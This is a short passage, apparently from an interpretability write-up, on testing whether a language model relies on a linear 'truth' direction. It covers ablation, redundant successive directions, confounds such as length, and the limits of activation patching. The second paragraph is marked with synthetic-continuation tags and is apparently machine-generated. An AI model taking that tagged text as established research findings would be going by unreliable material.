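and check whether the behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the model may still use the property through other directions. Ying and colleagues found five successive directions that could each detect truth on all their datasets, so removing the first would leave plenty for the model to use. Later layers might also recover the lost information from other tokens.

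Both tests depend on the negatives used to find the direction, because the direction may include a shortcut, such as length, that could also cause the change in the model's answers. Activation patching doesn't require choosing a direction, but it copies everything that differs between the two texts at the patched point, so the texts still need to be closely matched.
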